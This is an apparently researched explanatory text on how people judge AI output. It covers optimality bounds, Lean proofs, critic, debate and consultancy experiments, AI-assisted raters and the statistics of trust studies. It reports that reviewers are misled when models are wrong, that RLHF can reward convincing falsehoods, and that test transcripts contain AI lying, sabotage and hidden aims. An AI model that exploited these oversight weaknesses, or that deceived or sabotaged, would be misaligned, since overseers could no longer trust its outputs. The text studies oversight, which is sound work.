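optimality gap = (plan's driving time − lower bound) / lower bound

A solver can get a bound by solving an easier problem, such as one that ignores the customers' appointment times. Every plan that keeps the appointments is still allowed in the easier problem. So if the solver proves that no plan for the easier problem takes less than 30 hours, no plan for the real problem can either.

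This answers the question that the dispatcher with the 31-hour plan could not. If the software has proved a lower bound of 30 hours, no 24-hour plan exists and the firm is wasting at most one hour a day, a gap of 3.3%. A bound of 20 hours would give a gap of 55%, but the plan might still be the best possible, because the bound may be loose. A small gap is strong evidence that a plan is good, but users need to know that a large one is weak evidence that it is bad. Otherwise they may reject good plans that the solver hasn't had time to prove good.

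The gap applies only to the problem as it was described to the software. If the description allows every electrician to do every job, the plan may send someone without the right licence. The description may also use travel times from a quiet Sunday, or set the software to minimise driving when the firm cares more about fair workloads. A plan can therefore have a gap of zero and still be useless. One safeguard is to have two people describe the problem to the software separately and investigate any difference between the results.

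#### A proof that nobody needs to read

The most complete example comes from mathematics, where mathematicians and AI models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Suppose an AI model produces a 10-million-line Lean proof of a famous conjecture. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need almost four months to finish it, but the computer can check every line.

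People can accept such a result without trusting the model or finding its argument plausible. They need to check only that the final theorem is the conjecture they meant, that its definitions are the usual ones, and that the proof adds no assumptions.

A mistake in stating a theorem can make it true but worthless. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that a function called the zeta function equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from some known exceptions. If someone defined the function only in the region where its usual formula, an infinite sum, gives a finite answer, it would never equal zero. The "theorem" would then be true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Many mathematicians know how a famous conjecture should be stated and can spot such a mistake, but a firm's own description of what its software should do may have only one careful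 reader.

Experiments on outputs like these should include planted errors in the problem statement as well as in the solution. For example, participants could see a route plan with a proven optimality gap of zero for a problem that leaves out one customer's appointment. Comparing them with people who see the same plan but aren't shown the gap would test whether proof of optimality makes people less likely to notice that the problem was misstated.

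## Using AI to help people judge AI output

A computer can check a formal proof, but most of what AI models write has no such check, so developers rely heavily on human raters to judge its quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the training rewards both. Developers also use human judgements to test finished models, so the tests can miss the same false answers that the training rewarded.

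Shi and colleagues warn that the person judging AI output is becoming the "weak link" as models produce longer and more complex work. Researchers in scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, look for ways to use AI to help people judge that work.

| Mode | What happens | How it could expose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | A model lists faults in an answer, and a person checks them | One of the faults is real |
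| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person picks one | Each model points out the other's errors |
| Consultancy | One model argues for an assigned answer, and a person questions it | The model has no good reply |
| Candidate answers | A model gives its two or three likeliest answers with reasons, and a person chooses | The reasons for the right answer are better |
| Subtasks | A model splits up the task, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person | A mistake is easier to see in a small part |

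Consultancy mainly serves as a baseline for evaluating debate. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, to simulate an unreliable adviser.

### A critic that lists faults

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find faults in computer code. Contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded the changes, and rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. CriticGPT then learned to write critiques like those they rated highly.

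CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, change or add comments. They wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working without its help, but also reported more false or trivial faults. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

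False faults can make a good answer look bad. A longer list of faults is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques, not whether people then accepted good code and rejected bad code, so CriticGPT may have made reviewers stricter without making them better at telling good code from bad.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help reviewers, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. There was also no answer key, so some reviewers may have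 seen faults that did not exist.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that telling the truth would be a model's best way to win.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with people as debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories. Debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and short quotes that the software had confirmed were genuine. After each round, the judge estimated the probability of each answer and decided whether to continue. The score was

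score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who gave the right answer an 80% probability after two extra rounds would score −0.42, while one who gave it 50% at the start and stopped would score −1.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but made GPT-4 Turbo the debater. The researchers' software generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

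| | Advisers | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate between people beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04), although Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy partway through the project and the participants changed over time. Debate between people was also the only mode in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stopping at once. Its average score was −0.89, while the other three modes averaged between −1.16 and −1.24.

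Debate didn't help when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because it argued badly. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It also misled judges less often than people did. When GPT-4 was a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, judges chose that answer 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

More persuasive models could therefore make consultancy worse. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. In debate, extra persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more. This is the best evidence in these studies that debate will keep working as models improve, although it comes from AI judges and one kind of question.

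Both experiments depend on the debaters knowing something that the judge doesn't. A judge who has not read a story can learn a lot from one genuine quote. Khan and colleagues point out that without confirmed quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. In a dispute about a hard proof, by contrast, the judge may see every line and still not understand it.

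### Debates about facts

Two later experiments used real-world claims that judges already had opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims about the disease before and after questioning GPT-4o, which had relevant reference sources. They took part in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

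| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows are calculated here from the published counts. Consultancy moved people a long way in whichever direction the consultant argued, although it looks harmless on average. If the consultant's position is treated as advice, sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.58 to 0.67, while the threshold for agreeing (c) fell from −0.01 to −0.66.

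Debate's ten-point advantage also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If people reacted to consultants the same way regardless of accuracy, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Above that, people would do better still by copying the consultant's answer without listening to the arguments. Debate is therefore most useful when no single adviser has a good record.

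In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates in which neither debater had a private source. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the 507 participants answered questions about ten little-known topics in science and technology. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people in each began with a false general belief about their topic.

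In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultant group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. If the debate had only made people unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points, because each question had two options and guessing would produce 50%. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, too few for the final scores to differ clearly.

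Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Either rise could be due to chance, but accuracy rose in all three groups. Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy further. A vote that weighted people's separate answers by confidence did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When AI models were the judges, debate improved the accuracy of some and reduced that of others.

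In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, by contrast, people who read a two-sided debate did no better than people without help. Experiments with people support debate more strongly when it is compared with a single unreliable adviser than when it is compared with no adviser.

### Two candidate answers

A model can present alternatives without arguing for one side. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on questions about facts, long texts, reasoning and deception. The full dataset covered 1,886 questions and more than 420 human raters. The researchers offered help only on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and reported results for 122 of them.

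People working alone were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People also tended to favor the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

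Splitting up the task helped with questions that divided naturally into separate facts, but all 17 final answers about deception were wrong. The model had split each conversation by its subject, such as gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Across all 122 questions, 26.3% of the answers were right with splitting, slightly fewer than when people worked alone.

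### The October 2026 study

Shi and colleagues adapted both methods for a much larger study of tasks related to AI safety. It covered 3,957 items from eight datasets, including factual questions, robot plans that might be dangerous, and transcripts in which an AI might be lying or sabotaging its work. The researchers chose tasks that a screening model got wrong at least 30% of the time. Each item received three judgements in each of three modes, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The most common of the three answers in each mode counted as the group's answer.

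One group of raters worked alone. A second group saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a reason. The screen showed the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from following the model's top answer.

The third group worked on subtasks from Google's Gemini. The model stated the overall aim, split the item into parts and answered each part several times. If its answers to a part mostly agreed, it suggested an answer that the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining parts. The model then split unresolved parts further, or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

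The table compares people's accuracy on items that each model, working separately, got right and wrong.

| | People alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| *Three candidates, from Sonnet* | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| *Subtasks, from Gemini* | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got right | 78% | 89% |
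| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The percentages for items that the models got right can be calculated from the other published figures. Both kinds of help made people more accurate when the model was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. People's accuracy on detailed robot plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidates and to 84.9% with subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

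Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When the model's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of transcripts about lying, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Picking at random from three would have done better. Raters didn't know which candidate was the favourite, so they probably found the wrong answer, or the reason given for it, convincing in itself.

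Subtasks often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People therefore mostly reviewed the model's answers, although the mode was meant to collect their own.

The effects also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that people could look up. The assistants had no web search, but the models used for comparison did on these factual questions, so raters saw weaker advice than the models' own results suggest.

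#### How far the comparison can go

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, because they collected data on the three modes in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. For the robot plans, only 11 people judged without assistance, compared with 43 for subtasks, and those 11 may have been unusually good judges. Each method also used a different model, so the results can't show whether candidates or subtasks work better. Accuracy on the models' errors fell substantially with both methods, so a real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

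The researchers also found that small differences in how they processed the data could create false effects. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted group had about seven judgements per question instead of three because older data was included. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so assistance looked less helpful than it was. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers to subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks. They corrected both problems before calculating their results.

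### How an unchanged average can hide a loss

With three candidates, people's overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Per 100 items, they gained 4.8 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost 5.6 where it was wrong:

change in accuracy = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

The first number in each product is the share of items that Sonnet got right or wrong, and the second is the change in people's accuracy on those items.

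The gains and losses have very different value to a developer who already has Sonnet's answers, because catching a wrong answer adds something new, while agreeing with a right one just confirms it. People alone corrected Sonnet on 12.7 items in 100, but people with candidates corrected it on about 7. With subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two points, but corrections of Gemini fell from 13.2 to about 8 items in 100.

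A rater who copies every answer from Sonnet would be right 65.3% of the time, better than people working alone, but would never catch one of Sonnet's errors. Training Sonnet on such ratings would reward its mistakes along with its right answers. The higher average may be enough for a firm that only wants more right answers today, but that firm could use the model without the rater. Experiments on oversight therefore need to report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, as well as the average.

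### Why combining judgements still looks worthwhile

People and models fail on partly different items. Unassisted people and Sonnet had similar accuracy, but someone who always knew which to believe would be right 78.0% of the time, nearly 13 points better than Sonnet alone. A second AI is not a full substitute for people. On items set aside for testing, choosing perfectly between people and either model would give 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for choosing perfectly between the two models.

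However, part of this potential gain is luck. On questions with two options, a coin flip would be right about half the time when the model is wrong. Always choosing correctly between the coin flip and a model with 65.3% accuracy would give about 83% accuracy, although nobody could do this in practice. Many of the items had more than two possible answers, which leaves less room for luck, but 78.0% is still an upper limit. Asking a second group of people the same questions would help show how many of the corrections that group could repeat.

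Xu and colleagues found signs that some differences between what people and the model caught were not due to chance. In conversations where an assistant had a hidden aim, people were better at detecting social manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. In transcripts of sabotage, people caught things that resembled everyday fraud, and the model caught changes buried in routine work. These patterns come from reading examples, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as established rules.

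Nobody has found a reliable way to achieve much of the gain on such varied tasks. Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between people's answers and the model's, and reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and kind of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the more accurate of the person and the model. Confidence was somewhat informative, with ROC areas of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, but not enough to identify most of the errors. People also became more confident when they worked on subtasks, so the rule chose their answers more often even though they corrected fewer errors.

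Simpler combinations, such as asking a second person to settle disagreements, have worked on narrower tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest testing two other approaches on confidently wrong answers: showing evidence without a verdict, as the fact-checking assistant did, and collecting people's judgements before they see any advice.

The gap between people and models will probably grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that larger models write better critiques but also give answers that are harder to criticise. It also describes tests of oversight in four games, including debate and hiding a flaw in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. A method that works with today's models therefore needs retesting with each stronger model.

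## Running the study and judging the result

After choosing the solvers, modes and scores, the experimenter has to decide what each participant sees, how many people to recruit and which comparison will count as success. A careless choice here can ruin an otherwise well-designed study.

### Who sees what

Each participant should normally judge both good and poor output. Some people rate everything higher than others do, and comparing each person's ratings of a good solver and a poor one removes that difference.

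It is harder to decide whether each person should use one mode or both. If everyone uses both, the experimenter needs fewer people, but what people learn in the first mode carries over to the second. A dispatcher who has spent half an hour editing plans has a better idea of what a short route looks like, and will use that knowledge to judge plans she can only look at. Liu and colleagues showed everyone solvers with and without the progress display in their first study, but gave each person only one mode in their second. When people use both, the experimenter can check for carry-over by analysing only the results from the mode each person used first.

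The order of the solvers also matters, because people tire and because a mediocre plan looks better after a bad one. Liu and colleagues balanced the order with a Latin square, in which each solver appears once in every position. In the version below, each solver also directly follows each of the others exactly once.

| Participants | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Good, progress shown | Good, hidden | Poor, hidden | Poor, shown |
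| Group 2 | Good, hidden | Poor, shown | Good, shown | Poor, hidden |
| Group 3 | Poor, shown | Poor, hidden | Good, hidden | Good, shown |
| Group 4 | Poor, hidden | Good, shown | Poor, shown | Good, hidden |

Each problem should also appear with a good plan for some people and a poor plan for others. Liu and colleagues always showed easy problems before hard ones to let people build up their understanding, so their data can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of practice.

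### Testing the interaction directly

A mode helps people tell solvers apart if it widens the gap in trust between good and poor ones, so the key result is the mode-by-quality interaction. Researchers often test this incorrectly: they find a significant difference between the solvers in one mode but not in the other, and conclude that the modes differ. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this error among the likely reasons so many studies with too few people appear to find interactions.

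The second route-planning study shows how the shortcut can mislead. Trust in the good solver exceeded trust in the medium one by 0.9 standard errors when people could only look at the plans, and by 2.7 when they could edit them by hand. Only the second difference is significant. If the standard errors are equal in both groups, the two gaps differ by (2.7 − 0.9)/√2, or about 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. For editing with the re-optimise button, the same calculation gives 3.9, which is strong evidence of a difference from only looking. The claim that manual editing alone helps depends on the shortcut, but the study as a whole doesn't, because the researchers also tested the interaction across all three modes and all three solvers (p = 0.016).

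### How many people an interaction needs

Interactions are expensive to detect. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the arithmetic for a balanced two-by-two experiment. Suppose N people each give one rating, a quarter of them in each combination of mode and solver, and ratings within each quarter have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of the mode compares two halves of the sample:

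standard error = √[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample:

standard error = √[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the experimenter needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half that size.

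The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real effect of the stated size.

| Effect | Size | Total sample |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the mode | 1 point | 70 |
| Interaction | 1 point | 280 |
| Interaction | Half a point | 1,130 |

A study with 80% power for its main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. If the interaction does reach significance, its estimated size will be over three times the true size on average, because only a large overestimate can pass the test.

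In a later explanation, Gelman (2023) calls half the main effect a reasonable starting point for estimating the size of an interaction when a treatment works in roughly the same way on everyone. A mode that helps people judge solvers is different, because it should raise trust in good ones and lower it in poor ones. If it adds half a point to trust in the good solver and takes half a point from trust in the poor one, the main effect is zero and the interaction is a full point. The experimenter should therefore decide how much the gap in trust between the two solvers would have to widen to be worthwhile, and recruit enough people to detect that change.

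If each person rates both solvers and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the sample needed to detect a one-point interaction falls from 280 people to about 70. That is still far more than ten per mode, which under the same assumptions could reliably detect only a change of about 1.9 points in the gap. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) takes 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect of interest in psychology. *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory* reports a suggested sample of 200 for an interaction of that size, with one factor varying within people and one between them, and used that figure to plan recruitment.

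### Outputs are a sample too

Recruiting more people can't make up for having them all judge the same few outputs. Suppose a new mode's effect on how often people accept a wrong answer varies across wrong answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An experiment with four wrong answers then estimates the average effect with a standard error of at least 10 points (20/√4), even with a million participants. With 40 wrong answers, the minimum is about 3 points.

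An analysis that treats the outputs as fixed ignores this uncertainty, so its p-values are too small. The remedy is a model with random effects for both people and outputs, which treats each as a sample from a larger population. For decisions to accept or reject, the model could be

z(chance of accepting) = a + b × mode + g × right + k × mode × right + person + output

Here "mode" is 1 for the new mode and 0 for the old one, "right" is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and z is the function used to calculate d′. Then g is d′ in the old mode, and k is the change in d′ from the old mode to the new one. The "person" term lets people differ in how readily they accept outputs and how well they tell right from wrong. The "output" term lets some outputs be more convincing than others and the new mode help more with some than with others.

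Leaving out that last kind of variation can produce many false positives. Simulations in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* show false-positive rates of about 20% to 50%, instead of the intended 5%, when an analysis ignores how an effect varies between clusters of observations. Some researchers run one analysis over people and another over items, but according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate either. Right and wrong outputs are also different items, and the wrong ones may vary more in how convincing they are. In a similar case in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, a model that assumed equal variation in both sets of items estimated a value between the two true ones, which did little harm because the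 effect was large.

Data Colada points out that in a model of yes-or-no data, the sign of an interaction need not match its effect on the percentages. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in the old mode, and 95% and 75% in the new one. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, while d′ rises from 0.78 to 0.97. A researcher could truthfully report that the new mode helped or that it hurt, so she should choose the scale before seeing the data and publish all four percentages.

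### Five of ten against none of ten

In the second route-planning study, five of the ten people who could only look at the plans trusted the medium solver more than the good one, compared with none of the ten who had the re-optimise button. The study had only 20 people, so it is unclear how much this difference shows.

Fisher's exact test is designed for small counts like these. It assumes that the mode made no difference, so the same five people would have ranked the solvers wrongly in either group. There are 15,504 ways to choose five people from 20, and in 252 of them all five come from the group without the button, so the chance of that split is 1.6%. Doubling it to include the equally extreme split in the other direction gives p = 0.03.

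So the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is fragile. The p-value would be 0.14 if one person with the button had also ranked the solvers wrongly, or 0.09 if one person without it had ranked them correctly.

The sizes are even less certain than the direction.

| | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings without the button | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Wrong rankings with the button | 0% | 0% to 31% |
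| Difference | 50 points | 12 to 76 points |

The 31% is the highest rate of wrong rankings that a result of ten correct rankings out of ten doesn't rule out. If 31% of all users would rank the solvers wrongly, the chance of ten people all ranking them correctly would be about 2.5% (0.69¹⁰), which is the usual cut-off. Showing that fewer than 5% of users make this mistake would require 72 people, all ranking the solvers correctly.

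The comparison was also one of several the researchers could have picked. Two of the ten people without the button trusted the poor solver more than the good one, while none of those with the button did. Fisher's test gives p = 0.47 for that difference.

Judging by the counts of wrong rankings, people who could edit with the button were probably better at ranking the good and medium solvers, at least with these routes and participants. The trust ratings, which use more information than the counts, also suggest this. The counts don't show that the button prevents mistakes, or that people without it are only guessing. A replication should plan for a smaller benefit, and would need about 62 people in each mode to detect a fall in wrong rankings from 30% to 10%.

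### How these studies mislead

Most problems leave traces in the data, if the experimenter has recorded enough to find them.

| Problem | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the ceiling | Many people give the good solver the top rating in the old mode | Ask for estimates from 0 to 100, and report rankings with ties |
| No stakes | People decide very quickly, or a randomly chosen paid group acts differently | Pay for correct decisions |
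| Errors too obvious | People reject nearly every wrong output even in the old mode | Pilot subtler errors |
| Extra checking time | People take longer in the new mode | Add a group with the same time but without the new features |
| Practice | The advantage shrinks between early and late outputs, or by a second session | Test experienced users as well |
| Many outcomes | Only some of several similar measures reach significance | Name one main outcome in advance |
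| General caution | Acceptance falls for right and wrong outputs alike | Report both rates, d′ and c |

Time is hard to control for after the experiment. Comparing only people who took equally long in both modes could bias the result, because those who spent a long time on a plain answer without prompting may be unusually careful. The extra group avoids this problem because researchers assign the extra time at random.

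Even careful studies can produce false positives when they test many outcomes. With eight independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 34%. Liu and colleagues tested eight ratings in each study, and a strict correction for eight tests requires p below 0.006. In Study 1, the interaction between the progress display and solver quality meets this threshold for plan quality, functionality, dependability and faith, but narrowly misses it for overall trust (p = 0.009). In Study 2, no rating meets it, and the strongest result is for plan quality (p = 0.0098). The correction is too strict for correlated ratings like these, and it would have been unnecessary if the researchers had named overall trust as the main outcome beforehand. Still, the evidence for editing looks weaker after the correction than it does from the separate p-values.

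*The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* lists choices that researchers can make besides which outcomes to use, including whom to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which items to show. If researchers publish these decisions before the study begins, readers can see which ones changed.

General caution is the problem most easily mistaken for success, because it does reduce over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues note, for example, that disagreement makes people rely less on advice whether or not it is correct.

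### How far a result travels

An experiment with one task can't show whether its result holds for other tasks, however many people take part. The same interface can look excellent or useless depending on the task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a research team that tested two different tasks with the same design, the same kind of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on both.

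| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Their meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no clear difference on average.

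Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible reason for that disappointing result. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers shown afterwards. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes. When people had explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both, the combination did better by 0.30, but that figure comes from only 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The pattern still suggests that a display that fails in a single session without feedback might help people who can learn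 how often it misleads them.

The newest synthesis covers generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract results, and they plan to keep updating the analysis. By October 26, 2026, it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone.

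The second figure rests on 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Without that test, nobody can tell whether people used the AI with judgement or copied a system that was better than they were. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people working alone, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

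Unlike the 2024 analysis, the new one links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. In the new analysis, crowdworkers, who take part in many online studies, also gained less from AI than other participants did. Both results come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. The two meta-analyses also measure performance rather than people's ability to tell good output from poor.

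Results from novices may not apply to experts. Most reliance experiments use novices, and nearly half of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. An expert may recognise errors that a novice can't, but may also rely on habits that a new display doesn't change. It is hard to guess whether experts will do better or worse than novices, so a firm should test an interface on some of its own staff before relying on a result from novices.

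Newer models change both how often a solver is wrong and what its errors look like. If a study reports acceptance rates separately for right and wrong outputs, readers can adjust its results for a more accurate solver, but not for subtler errors or less watchful users. Measuring those effects requires a new experiment, which is easier to run if the original researchers have published their tasks and software.

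### Checking the claim "this interface calibrates trust"

Here is an invented abstract:

> We tested an interface that shows an AI contract checker's reasoning and found that it calibrates trust. Sixty law students each judged the same 20 answers, 16 right and 4 wrong, using either this interface or a plain one. Students with the new interface trusted the checker less (4.1 against 4.9 out of 7, p = 0.01) and accepted fewer wrong answers (45% against 65%, p = 0.02).

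| Question | Answer for this abstract |
|---|---|
| Who decided which outputs were right? | Unknown |
| Did people judge both right and wrong outputs? | Yes, but only four wrong ones |
| Did the researchers test the mode-by-quality interaction? | No sign of it |
| How did acceptance of right outputs change? | Unknown |
| Did people do better than by accepting everything? | Unknown; accepting everything would give 80% correct decisions |
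| Could time or general caution explain the result? | Yes, and the lower trust rating fits general caution |
| Were there enough people and outputs? | Doubtful, with 30 people per mode and four wrong answers |
| Whom does the result cover? | Law students using one checker |

The acceptance rate for right answers matters most. Suppose students with the plain interface accepted 90% of them. The table shows two possible results for the new interface, both consistent with the abstract.

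| | Plain interface | New: right answers unaffected | New: general caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| d′ | 0.90 | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 83% | 73% |

If students still accepted 90% of right answers, the interface helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. If they accepted only 78%, it only made them more suspicious, and they would have made better decisions with the plain interface.
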